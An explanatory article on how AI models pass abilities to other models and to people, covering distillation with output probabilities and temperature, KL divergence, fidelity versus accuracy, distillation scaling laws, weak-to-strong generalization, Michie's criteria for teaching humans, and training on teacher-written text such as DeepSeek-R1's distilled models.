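# How AI models pass what they have learned to later models and to people

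## What is transferred, by which routes, and how success is measured

Knowledge transfer from an AI model means passing what the model can do to a recipient that cannot yet do it. The recipient may be a smaller and cheaper model, a stronger successor, another company's model, or a person who has to use the system or check its work. The obstacle is much the same in each case, because a model's abilities lie in billions of numbers that no programmer wrote and nobody can interpret. The recipient therefore has to rebuild the ability by learning from the model's output. The rebuilt version is often weaker than the original and occasionally better, and it can include habits that nobody meant to pass on.

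The most common procedure is distillation, in which engineers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

### How a language model learns

Most of the research concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected computing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training changes only the weights, so whatever the model has learned must be in them.

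The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For example, after "The capital of Australia is", a model might give Canberra a probability of 0.80, Sydney 0.15 and Melbourne 0.05. (These figures are invented, and a real model would spread a little probability over many thousands of other tokens.) The software around the network picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Repeating this process produces an essay one token at a time. Many recent models write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate working, before the answer, and they produce both in the same way.

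The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous amount of general text. At each position, an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the token that comes next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After weeks or months, this produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but has not been trained to behave in any particular way.

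Post-training follows. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the same kind of training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying example answers. A person or an automatic check scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

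### Why the weights do not simply carry over

A file of model weights can be copied exactly. Anyone with the file and the matching software can run the same model or train it further, and developers routinely do so. For example, Google DeepMind (2026) says it built its robotics model Gemini Robotics ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Copying weights from one model to another works as long as the design stays the same. A network's architecture fixes how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect, and therefore how many weights there are and what each one multiplies. Each weight does its job only in combination with the others, so a successor with more layers, or a different kind of layer, has no place where the old number would do the same job. Even two networks of identical design generally store what they have learned in different places if they start from different random weights.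 Engineers can expand a trained network into a larger one of a related design, but this ties the new model to the old one's design choices.

A developer may choose to train a new model from scratch. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Google's flagship model of that November as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". This rules out inherited weights, but earlier Gemini models may still have written some of the text used to train the new one. The other routes matter because they allow this kind of indirect inheritance.

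A person can open the file and look at the numbers, but no number stands for a fact or a rule. The network forms its own internal features during training. Each feature typically spreads over many weights, and each weight contributes to many features. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists poor understanding of models' inner workings among the technical reasons their risks are hard to manage.

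### The routes

| Route | What the recipient receives | Do the recipient's weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | The teacher's probability for every possible next token, at each position in a text | Yes |
| Generated text | Answers, reasoning traces or whole documents that the teacher wrote | Yes |
| Corrections of the student's attempts | The teacher's scores or probabilities for text that the student wrote | Yes |
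| Documents read at the time of use | Instructions, notes or scripts, as part of the model's input | No |
| Concepts and explanations for people | Rules, examples or explanations that a person can study | A person has none; the learning happens in memory |

Transfer through output probabilities gives the student the most detail per token. In the Australian example, the student learns that Canberra is the best continuation and also that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne. Engineers often soften these probabilities first with a setting called temperature. This route requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and in the standard form the teacher and student must share a vocabulary so that their lists of probabilities line up.

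With generated text, the student receives only the token the teacher picked, such as "Canberra". Generated text carries less information, but collecting it doesn't require access to the teacher's internals, so anyone who can send questions to a model can do it. Text that a model has written or rewritten for training is called synthetic data.

In both procedures, the student trains on text it did not write, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) treats this weakness as central. If a student makes a wrong step halfway through a mathematical solution, for example, the teacher's own solution doesn't show how to continue, because it never included that step. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes the attempt, and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each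 point the student reached. However, even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance when the preceding text already contains mistakes.

Documents pass on knowledge without training the receiving model. The model loads a file of written instructions when a task calls for them and follows them as well as it can. A model of almost any architecture can use the file if it can read the language, and people can both use and correct it. The file leaves out anything its writer cannot put into words, and the model loses the benefit as soon as the file is no longer in its input.

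People learn more slowly than student models, which can train on millions of examples. A person might spend an hour on a few pages, so whatever the model has learned must first be condensed into a rule, a diagram or a few well-chosen cases that the person can use with what they already know.

### KL divergence

Training a student on probabilities requires a number for how far its distribution is from the teacher's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same tokens, it is

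KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) × log [ p(a) / q(a) ]

where the sum runs over every token a. It equals zero when the two distributions are the same and is positive otherwise. Let the teacher's probabilities for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne be 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 as before, and the student's 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. With natural logarithms, the three terms come to about 0.230, −0.104 and −0.035, and the divergence from teacher to student is about 0.092.

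Swapping the two distributions changes the result to about 0.105. Because KL divergence depends on the order, it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. With the teacher first (forward KL), the sum weights each token by the teacher's probability, so the penalty is large when the student gives very little probability to a token that is plausible under the teacher. With the student first (reverse KL), the penalty is large when the student gives substantial probability to a token that has almost none under the teacher. A small student that cannot match its teacher exactly will therefore learn a different distribution depending on which order is used.

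The standard loss for learning from output probabilities is the cross-entropy between teacher and student. Song and Zheng write it as the entropy of the teacher's distribution plus the forward KL divergence. The entropy does not depend on the student, so reducing the loss reduces the divergence by the same amount.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Whether a transfer has worked depends on its purpose. The simplest measure is task accuracy, the share of problems not seen in training that the student answers correctly. This may be enough for someone who only wants a cheap model that does the job. However, it does not show whether the student got its skill from the teacher, or whether it will fail in the same cases as the teacher.

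Fidelity is how often the student gives the same output as the teacher, right or wrong. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured it both as the share of test items on which the two models have the same top choice and as the average KL divergence from teacher to student. The KL measure is stricter. In the Australian example, both models put Canberra first, so their top choices agree completely, but the divergence is 0.092.

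Two models can agree often without one having learned from the other, because accurate models agree on right answers. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three separately trained models that score 55%, 75% and 95% on a test. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of the items, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%, so the 75% model looks like the better copy. As a control, they distil another student, by the same procedure, from an unrelated teacher. If that student agrees with the original teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement comes from general competence.

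Accuracy and fidelity can move in opposite directions. Stanton and colleagues distilled an image classifier into a network of identical design, so the student had the capacity to match its teacher. When they used little data for distillation, the student was more accurate than the teacher, which was possible only because it was not a perfect copy. As they added artificial images, the student matched the teacher more closely and its accuracy fell. When the teacher was instead an ensemble of three networks, fidelity and accuracy rose together, although the student still fell well short of matching the teacher.

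Later results differ on how closely fidelity is related to the student's performance. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the gains from distillation, even on small datasets, though fidelity never reached 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) studies language models and reports only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between the student's agreement with its teacher and its performance. Part of the difference may come from how the papers measure agreement. The first counts matching top choices, while the second compares whole responses by their wording and by a numerical estimate of their meaning. Two correct solutions to the same problem can be worded very differently.

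### The share of a gap recovered

A third measure suits the odd case in which the teacher is weaker than the student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, devised it at OpenAI, where they used small models supervising large ones as a stand-in for people supervising machines more capable than themselves. For each task they needed three results:

- the weak performance, from a small model trained on correct answers;
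- the weak-to-strong performance, from a large model trained on the small model's answers, errors and all;
- the strong ceiling, from the large model trained on correct answers.

The performance gap recovered (PGR), as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it out, is then

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the small supervisor model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that training on the supervisor's flawed answers worked as well as training on correct ones. The PGR is negative if the student scores below its supervisor. It is unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small, since with a two-point gap, a one-point change in the student's score moves the PGR by 0.5.

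The teacher also passes less to the student here than in ordinary distillation. Burns and colleagues argue that the large model already has the relevant ability from pretraining, and that the weak supervisor only needs to draw it out. Calculating PGR requires a ceiling, which is the large model's performance when trained on correct answers, and there will be no such answers for tasks that people cannot evaluate. Researchers can therefore compute PGR only in experiments on tasks with known answers, and hope that the results also hold for tasks without them.

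### Teaching a person, and Michie's criteria

People have no output probabilities to compare, so the natural test is to teach them, take the material away and see what they can do unaided. The material is removed because someone who scores well with the model's answer on the screen may have learned nothing.

The idea goes back to 1988, when Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, proposed judging machine learning by how well people can understand what it learns, as well as by its predictions. He set three criteria. The weak criterion requires a system's predictions to improve as it gets more data. The strong criterion also requires the system to express its hypotheses in symbolic form, such as rules. The ultra-strong criterion adds that the system must teach its hypotheses to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the data.

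*Learning to Play* (2026) places most modern machine learning in the weak class, including AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players. AlphaGo's weights held a great deal about Go, but the program output only moves. Language models are harder to place because they will produce an explanation of anything on request, and an explanation that reads well may not describe what the weights do. The ultra-strong criterion avoids this problem by requiring that people perform better after studying the explanation, which researchers can test.

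The computer scientists Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, give the criterion as a subtraction. Researchers draw two separate groups at random from the same population. One group studies a set of examples. The other studies what the machine produced from those examples. Both then work on new cases without further sight of the material, and the effect of the explanation is

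E = (mean score after the machine's explanation) − (mean score after self-study)

A positive E, with suitable statistical tests, is the least that a claim of ultra-strong learning requires.

In what Ai and colleagues describe as the first trial to meet the criterion, the explanations were logic programs that a machine had learned. Undergraduates had to work out a rule in a made-up branch of chemistry. Of the 22 students who had only the examples, one found the rule, and the other 21 averaged 1.8 correct answers out of 7. A separate group of 21, who saw the machine's rules from the start, averaged 4.3. That is a large effect for a short lesson, but these students already had a good background in logic programming and could read rules in a form that most people would not understand.

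E can also be negative. Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people simple two-person games with the help of machine-learned theories. The study describes a cognitive window, a limit on what a human learner can usefully take in. Theories within this window made people significantly better at the game than learning alone did, while theories outside it made them significantly worse. High ratings from another model can't replace a trial with people, since Ai and colleagues found that explanations written by language models and rated highly by other language models gave people no advantage over self-study.

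## Learning from a teacher's output probabilities

Distillation began as a way to save storage space and computing time. In the early 2000s, the most accurate classifiers were often ensembles, which combine the predictions of hundreds or thousands of separate models. An ensemble that large would not fit on a hearing aid and was too slow for a search engine. *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) proposed training one smaller, faster model to imitate the ensemble.

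Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and most of its present form. They thought researchers had been slow to pursue the idea because people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how that knowledge could move to a network with a different architecture. They suggested treating the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs that another network can also learn.

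### Temperature

The last layer of a network produces a raw score, or logit, for each option. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of option i, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Take three options with scores of 5, 3 and 1:

| Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
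| 3 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

(Both columns add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The options stay in the same order, but the first is about 55 times as probable as the third at T = 1 and only 2.7 times as probable at T = 4. Researchers call the teacher's probabilities soft targets, whereas a hard target gives all the probability to the correct answer.

The student learns from the smaller probabilities which wrong answers are nearly right. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a teacher gives one handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. For a 2 written differently, these probabilities are reversed. The difference reflects the shape of each digit, but at T = 1 it has almost no effect on training, because the loss weights each option by the teacher's probability and both probabilities are close to zero. Raising the temperature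 makes them large enough to affect training. The student trains at the same raised temperature and returns to T = 1 when it is used.

### The combined loss, and why it contains T²

When the correct answers are available, the student can learn from both kinds of target. The combined loss is

L = (1 − α) × CE(correct answer, student at T = 1) + α × T² × CE(teacher at T, student at T)

where CE is the cross-entropy and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the correct answers than on the soft targets. They kept some weight on the correct answers because a small student usually cannot match the teacher exactly, and it helps if the student's errors lean towards the right answer.

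The factor T² makes up for a side effect of softening. Training changes the weights according to the gradient, which is how quickly the loss changes as each of the student's scores changes. Without the factor, the gradient of the soft term for score z_i is

(q_i − p_i) / T

where q_i is the student's softened probability and p_i the teacher's. This already divides by T once. A high temperature also pushes both distributions towards uniform, so the difference between q_i and p_i itself shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T. If there are N options, the teacher's score is v_i, and both sets of scores average zero, the gradient at high temperatures is approximately

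(z_i − v_i) / (N × T²)

Suppose the teacher's scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the student's are 4, 3 and 2. The soft term's gradient on the student's first score is about −0.0218 at T = 4 and −0.0054 at T = 8, so doubling the temperature cuts it to about a quarter. The hard term doesn't shrink like this, so raising the temperature alone would reduce the teacher's influence. Multiplying the soft term by T² keeps the balance between the two terms roughly constant.

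At high temperatures, distillation is approximately the same as reducing the squared differences between the student's scores and the teacher's, which is how Caruana's group had earlier trained its small models. At lower temperatures, the teacher's very negative scores have little effect on the student. These scores may be noise, since the teacher's own training hardly constrains them, or they may carry information. In the digit experiments described below, the best temperature depended on the size of the student. With 300 or more units in each layer, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well, but with 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best.

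### The digit experiments

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their teacher made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from the labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20, which closed about nine-tenths of the gap with the teacher. The teacher had trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, but the smaller network saw no shifted images, so it may have learned some tolerance of shifts from the soft targets alone.

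They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors, of which 133 were on the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of the errors came from the bias for 3, a constant that the network adds to the score for that digit. Training had made this constant very low because none of the images was a 3. After the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student made 109 errors in all and recognised 98.6% of the threes. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

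The researchers chose the value 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test images themselves, so the 98.6% figure is optimistic. But even before the correction, the student classified 877 of the 1,010 threes correctly. In a harsher test, the student was trained only on 7s and 8s, and a similar adjustment reduced its error rate from 47.3% to 13.2%.

The method also worked on a commercial-scale problem. Google's speech recogniser for Android used a network that classified short slices of sound. A slightly outdated version of that network got 58.9% of the slices right, an ensemble of ten such networks got 61.1%, and a single network distilled from the ensemble got 60.8%. The share of words transcribed wrongly fell from 10.9% to 10.7% with either the ensemble or the distilled network.

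### Why students often fail to match their teachers

Hinton and colleagues judged their students by accuracy. Stanton and colleagues also measured fidelity, meaning how closely a student matches its teacher, and found that it was often low. On handwritten digits, a small student of the same design as its teacher agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, even the best training recipe produced a student that agreed with its teacher, an ensemble of five larger networks, only 86% of the time. Students distilled from a completely different teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as much.

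Lack of capacity cannot be the main reason, because agreement was also low when teacher and student had identical designs. It was also low in other types of network, on a larger image collection and on text. Giving the student more images, or images the teacher had not trained on, helped only a little. The student did not match the teacher even on the data the student was trained on.

To find out why, Stanton and colleagues distilled a network into another with the same architecture. After 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training images, and after 5,000 passes on 83%. The student could have matched the teacher perfectly by having the same weights, but training did not find them. They then started the student from a blend of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, training settled on a different,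 worse solution. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Training moves the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, so a student that starts far from the teacher can get stuck in a different low region of the loss. Starting both networks from the same random weights did not change how well their outputs matched.

A student with low fidelity can still be more accurate than one trained on labels alone. One reason is that soft targets discourage the student from becoming too certain about individual training examples. This effect, called regularisation, helps on new data even if the student learns little that is specific to the teacher. Another reason is that an imperfect copy will not repeat all of the teacher's mistakes.

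*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) tested the regularisation explanation by also training control students for each teacher on an uninformative target that gave every class the same probability. Across more than 4,000 models for images, sound and text, these control students frequently improved more in accuracy and loss than the students with a real teacher. Real teachers sometimes made their students' outputs more similar to their own, though often only marginally. When the effect was substantial, the students' agreement with the teacher rose more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones.

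Part of that imbalance may arise because two accurate models already agree on most of the right answers, which leaves less room for agreement there to increase. The language experiments also used very small models trained on Shakespeare. Regularisation and the transfer of information from the teacher both seem to be real effects. Regularisation cannot explain the student that recognised threes it had never seen, because a uniform target contains no information about threes.

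*Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) also found little connection between closer imitation and better results, this time on images. Teacher and student agreed about equally often in all four pairs tested, but accuracy improved significantly only in students of one design, and only when they copied the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities.

The effect of temperature on fidelity is also unsettled. Stanton and colleagues got noticeably better agreement at T = 4 than at T = 1 when they distilled ensembles, but Mason-Williams and colleagues found that higher temperatures significantly reduced the transfer.

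### The capacity gap

A better teacher produces a better student up to a point, beyond which the student can get worse. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) considered two explanations for this in image classifiers. The student might copy the large teacher well without becoming more accurate, or it might be unable to copy it. The measurements favoured the second explanation, since students' predictions differed most from their teachers' when the teachers were largest, and those students were also the least accurate.

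Researchers call this the capacity gap, and it depends on the student's training as well as its size. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a gap in learning capacity, which includes both what the network could represent and how well training can find a good solution. In the paper's experiments with language models, the KL divergence between teacher and student always increased as the teacher improved. The better targets outweigh this poorer imitation only at first.

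### Distillation scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how good a model will be from its size and the amount of data it trains on. Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, worked out such a law for distillation during pretraining. "Good" here means a low loss, the model's cross-entropy on text held back from training. Their law is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A / N_S^α′ + B / D_S^β′)^γ′

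with the following quantities:

- L_S is the student's loss after distillation;
- L_T is the teacher's loss;
- L̃_S is the loss the student would reach with ordinary training on the same number of tokens;
- N_S is the number of parameters (weights) in the student, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary;
- D_S is the number of tokens in the student's distillation data.

The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The first term is the teacher's loss, and everything after the plus sign is the extra loss from imperfect imitation. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more tokens, so a student with unlimited size and training data would match its teacher's loss. The formula also includes the capacity gap, because a lower teacher loss reduces the first term but increases the extra loss, and the student gets worse once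 the increase exceeds the reduction. How fast the extra loss grows depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student could reach on its own, and the constant d₁ marks where the rate changes.

The experiments used models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In one set, the researchers trained students of many sizes from each of six teachers, under four compute budgets. In another, they held the students fixed and varied the teachers' size and training data separately. These two properties affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher with long training and a large one with short training were interchangeable if their losses were equal. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities alone, without a hard term, and at T = 1, which gave the best students.

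The fitted law predicted losses to within about 1%, including for stronger models than those used to fit it. It is still an approximation, because some students in the experiments did better than their teachers. The formula doesn't allow this, since its constants are all positive and the student's predicted loss is therefore always higher than the teacher's.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested whether only the teacher's loss matters. They trained 24 teachers, using four model sizes and six amounts of data, and used each to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. On text like the training data, the teacher's loss predicted the student's improvement regardless of the teacher's size, as Busbridge and colleagues had found. On other kinds of text, smaller teachers trained for longer often helped more than larger teachers with a lower loss.

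They also observed the capacity gap on 15 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Among the teachers trained on the most data, the one the same size as the student raised the student's average score by 4.3% over ordinary pretraining, while the largest, with 8 billion parameters, raised it by only 2.8%. These are relative gains on an average score of about 40%, so the resulting scores differ by only around 0.6 percentage points, and Lu and Liu describe the test scores as noisy. The pattern is more convincing because they also found it on unfamiliar text.

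### When distillation is worth the computing time

Comparing distilled and ordinary students on the same number of tokens leaves out the computation used to run the teacher. Training the student takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running it, because training also computes how to change the weights. The teacher only has to be run. A teacher seven times the size of the student therefore adds 7/3, or about 2.3, times the computation of training the student. The largest teacher in Lu and Liu's experiments would add about 1.6 times the computation of training its student, and their gains do not account for this.

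Busbridge and colleagues used their law to compare the two methods at equal total compute. The result depends on which costs the developer counts:

- If the developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training always gives a better student for the same compute.
- If a suitable teacher already exists, or will serve other purposes too, distillation gives a better student up to a certain budget.
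- Above that budget, ordinary training catches up, even if the teacher costs nothing. The budget at which this happens rises with the size of the student.

A student trained on a very large amount of text can learn the patterns of language directly, while a distilled student is limited by the teacher's errors and its own imperfect imitation. Distillation helps most when there is little data or compute for training the student. It also suits a company that already has a large model and wants several smaller ones.

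The saving probably comes from the uncertainty of language. A training text shows only one way a sentence continued, although several were plausible. *ALRA* (2026) found that, across about 3.9 million tokens, the teacher's most probable token was the actual next token only 53% of the time. The teacher's probabilities give the student the plausible alternatives at once, which it would otherwise have to infer from many similar sentences. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiment on GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019, distillation reached a given loss in fewer training steps than ordinary training, and the reduction was largest on text where the next token was hardest to predict. The uncertainty of language may also explain why language models do well at T = 1, since their probabilities are often spread out already, while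 a digit classifier nearly always puts almost all the probability on one digit.

A developer who plans to train several students can store the teacher's probabilities and reuse them. Storing all of them is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens and a trillion training tokens, they would fill about 260 petabytes at two bytes per number. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) describes the usual compromise of keeping only the k highest scores at each position and recomputing the probabilities from those. The student then learns nothing about how the teacher ranked the less likely tokens.

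### Use in released models

*Gemma 2* (2024) reports that Google trained the smaller models in that family on a larger model's token probabilities, and that Gemini 1.5 also used distillation. The clearest recent account is *Ministral 3* (2026), the report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral AI. Mistral started with the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 and removed the layers and connections that seemed to matter least. It trained the resulting 14-billion-parameter model to match the original's probabilities, then cut that model down to 8 billion parameters and later 3 billion, distilling again each time.

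The training took between 1 and 3 trillion tokens. By comparison, the report gives 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 15 trillion for Llama 3, two families that did not start from a larger model's weights. Before post-training, the models scored as follows (in percent):

| Test | Teacher (24B) | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA (recall of facts) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
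| MATH (mathematics problems) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

The smaller models lost much more on factual recall than on academic knowledge, and they lost the most on mathematics with images. All three beat their teacher on written mathematics, so they must have learned some of it from something other than copying the teacher, most likely the new training text. The scores combine the effects of distillation, the inherited weights and the training data, so they don't measure the effect of distillation alone.

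Mistral also ran into the capacity gap in pretraining, where a stronger teacher did not produce a stronger student. A stronger teacher did help in post-training, where the company used the larger Mistral Medium 3. For pretraining, a post-trained teacher produced students with better test scores than a base-model teacher did, and training the teacher on human preferences helped further. Distillation also made the 3-billion-parameter model more stable, after ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning traces made it repetitive and long-winded.

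Developers still disagree about how far to rely on the teacher. Mistral got better results from training with the forward KL divergence alone than from any mixture with ordinary next-token training. Busbridge and colleagues found little difference between using the divergence alone and mixing, while Lu and Liu generally found mixing better. The teacher's strength may explain these different results. In Lu and Liu's experiments, the best weight on the teacher was low for weak teachers and mostly rose as the teachers got stronger, and Mistral's teacher was much stronger than its students.

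Reports are also mixed on whether the method helps at all. Busbridge and colleagues list the Gemma, Gemini and Minitron families and Apple's own models as cases where distillation in pretraining beat ordinary training, but also cite a 2024 study in which it produced less capable models. Lu and Liu observe that recent commercial models rely mainly on text written by a teacher and much less on its probabilities.

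## Learning from text the teacher writes

Text gives the student less information per token than the teacher's probabilities do, but it works even if the two models have different vocabularies. Developers can also check a finished answer before training on it.

### From prompts to training examples

Developers choose a set of prompts, have the teacher write answers, throw out the bad ones and fine-tune the student on the rest. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January, describes each step in detail. DeepSeek used the resulting data to train R1 and six smaller models.

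Most of the prompts were questions in mathematics and programming, with some in science and logic. A version of R1 from partway through its training wrote several answers to each, and the engineers kept only the correct ones. When a simple rule could not check an answer, they had DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models, judge whether it matched the reference answer. They also removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read.

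Checking code took extra work because programming contests do not publish their official tests. For an earlier batch of training data, DeepSeek had a model write programs that generated test inputs. The engineers discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, then selected tests that exposed known wrong solutions.

This process produced about 600,000 examples of reasoning. DeepSeek added about 200,000 more on tasks such as writing and translation, for a total of 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens. The engineers then fine-tuned each smaller model on the whole set two or three times, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. According to the report, creating R1's fine-tuning data took 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU hours used to turn the base model into R1.

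### What a sample leaves out

In the earlier temperature example, the least likely of the three options had a probability of about 0.016 at T = 1. A student that trains on text gets only one token drawn from the three, and about 98.4% of the time that token is one of the other two options.

Repeated sampling recovers the probability slowly. The standard error of an estimate from n independent samples is

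√( p(1 − p) / n )

so estimating a probability of 0.016 with a standard error of 0.005 takes 0.016 × 0.984 / 0.005², or about 630 samples. The option turns up about ten times in those 630, and the standard error is still nearly a third of the probability itself. Some of the information that helped Hinton's digit classifiers would be almost impossible to recover this way, since an option with a probability of one in a million appears on average once in a million samples.

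With unlimited samples, training on the teacher's text would aim at the same target as training on its probabilities. If the teacher draws token a with probability p(a), and the student gives it probability q(a), the student's loss on that token is −log q(a). The average loss over many draws is −Σ p(a) log q(a), which is the cross-entropy between teacher and student. A real training set rarely repeats a long passage, so the student usually gets one sample at each point and has to generalise from similar passages. If the developer always takes the teacher's most probable token, which is a common setting, even unlimited samples would give the wrong target, because the less likely tokens never appear.

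### What filtering adds

Suppose a teacher solves a problem in one attempt out of four. If it writes 16 answers, there is a 99% chance that at least one is correct. The student trains only on the correct answers, so its training text for this problem is better than the teacher's typical answer.

The size of the change has a simple formula. Let P be the probability that the teacher's answer is correct. Filtering sets the probability of every wrong answer to zero and divides the probability of every correct one by P. The KL divergence from the filtered distribution to the teacher's own is then

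log(1 / P)

The extra information is zero if the teacher is always right and about 1.39 if it is right a quarter of the time. It comes from the answer key or the software tests, which the teacher did not have when it wrote the answer.

R1's own results on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, give an idea of how much there is to gain. Its single attempts were correct 79.8% of the time, and when it made 64 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct for 90% of them.

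Filtering can only select from the answers the teacher produces, so problems the teacher never solves drop out of the training set and leave it skewed towards easier ones. Checking only the final answer also lets through correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. Some tasks have no answer key. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that comparing answers with a known answer works well when they are short and definite, but does not extend easily to long pieces of writing, where someone has to judge the quality.

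### The imitation models of 2023

Judgements of quality misled many people about the first models trained on ChatGPT's answers. In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned freely available models on text from ChatGPT and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT itself. One of them, Vicuna, supposedly reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They collected ChatGPT conversations posted online, along with answers from a public dataset, and fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the students' answers as equal or better.

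Tests with known answers gave a different picture. The researchers found no improvement over the base models in factual knowledge, coding or problem solving, and sometimes a decline. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31%, the scores were as follows (in percent):

| Training text from ChatGPT | 7B student | 13B student |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
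| Conversations on all subjects | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

The students learned mostly style from the conversations. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the student with the most training text did so 81% of the time. This was close to the 83% rate at which two separate ChatGPT answers to the same question matched in this respect. The students also copied ChatGPT's confident tone, and crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss their mistakes. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, showed the same pattern when the researchers used it as the judge, so a model grader would not have solved the problem. Copying ChatGPT's style also made the students' output less toxic.

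Gudibande and colleagues explain the result by arguing that fine-tuning adds little to what a model knows and mostly draws out knowledge it already has. Their imitation data was roughly a thousandth of the size of a pretraining set. Fine-tuning may even do harm if the teacher's answers contain facts the student never learned, because it trains the student to answer confidently without knowing the facts. The narrow set of factual questions worked much better and closed about two-thirds of the gap between the 13-billion-parameter base model and ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that developers of open models would gain more from improving base models than from collecting more imitation data.

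### DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

Less than two years later, DeepSeek got strong results from the same basic method. Its engineers also ran a useful comparison, in which they took the 32-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained one copy on R1's text and another by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The scores, with R1's own for reference, were (in percent):

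| Test | Distilled from R1 | Reinforcement learning | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 72.6 | 47.0 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.3 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1 | 55.0 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2 | 40.2 | 65.9 |

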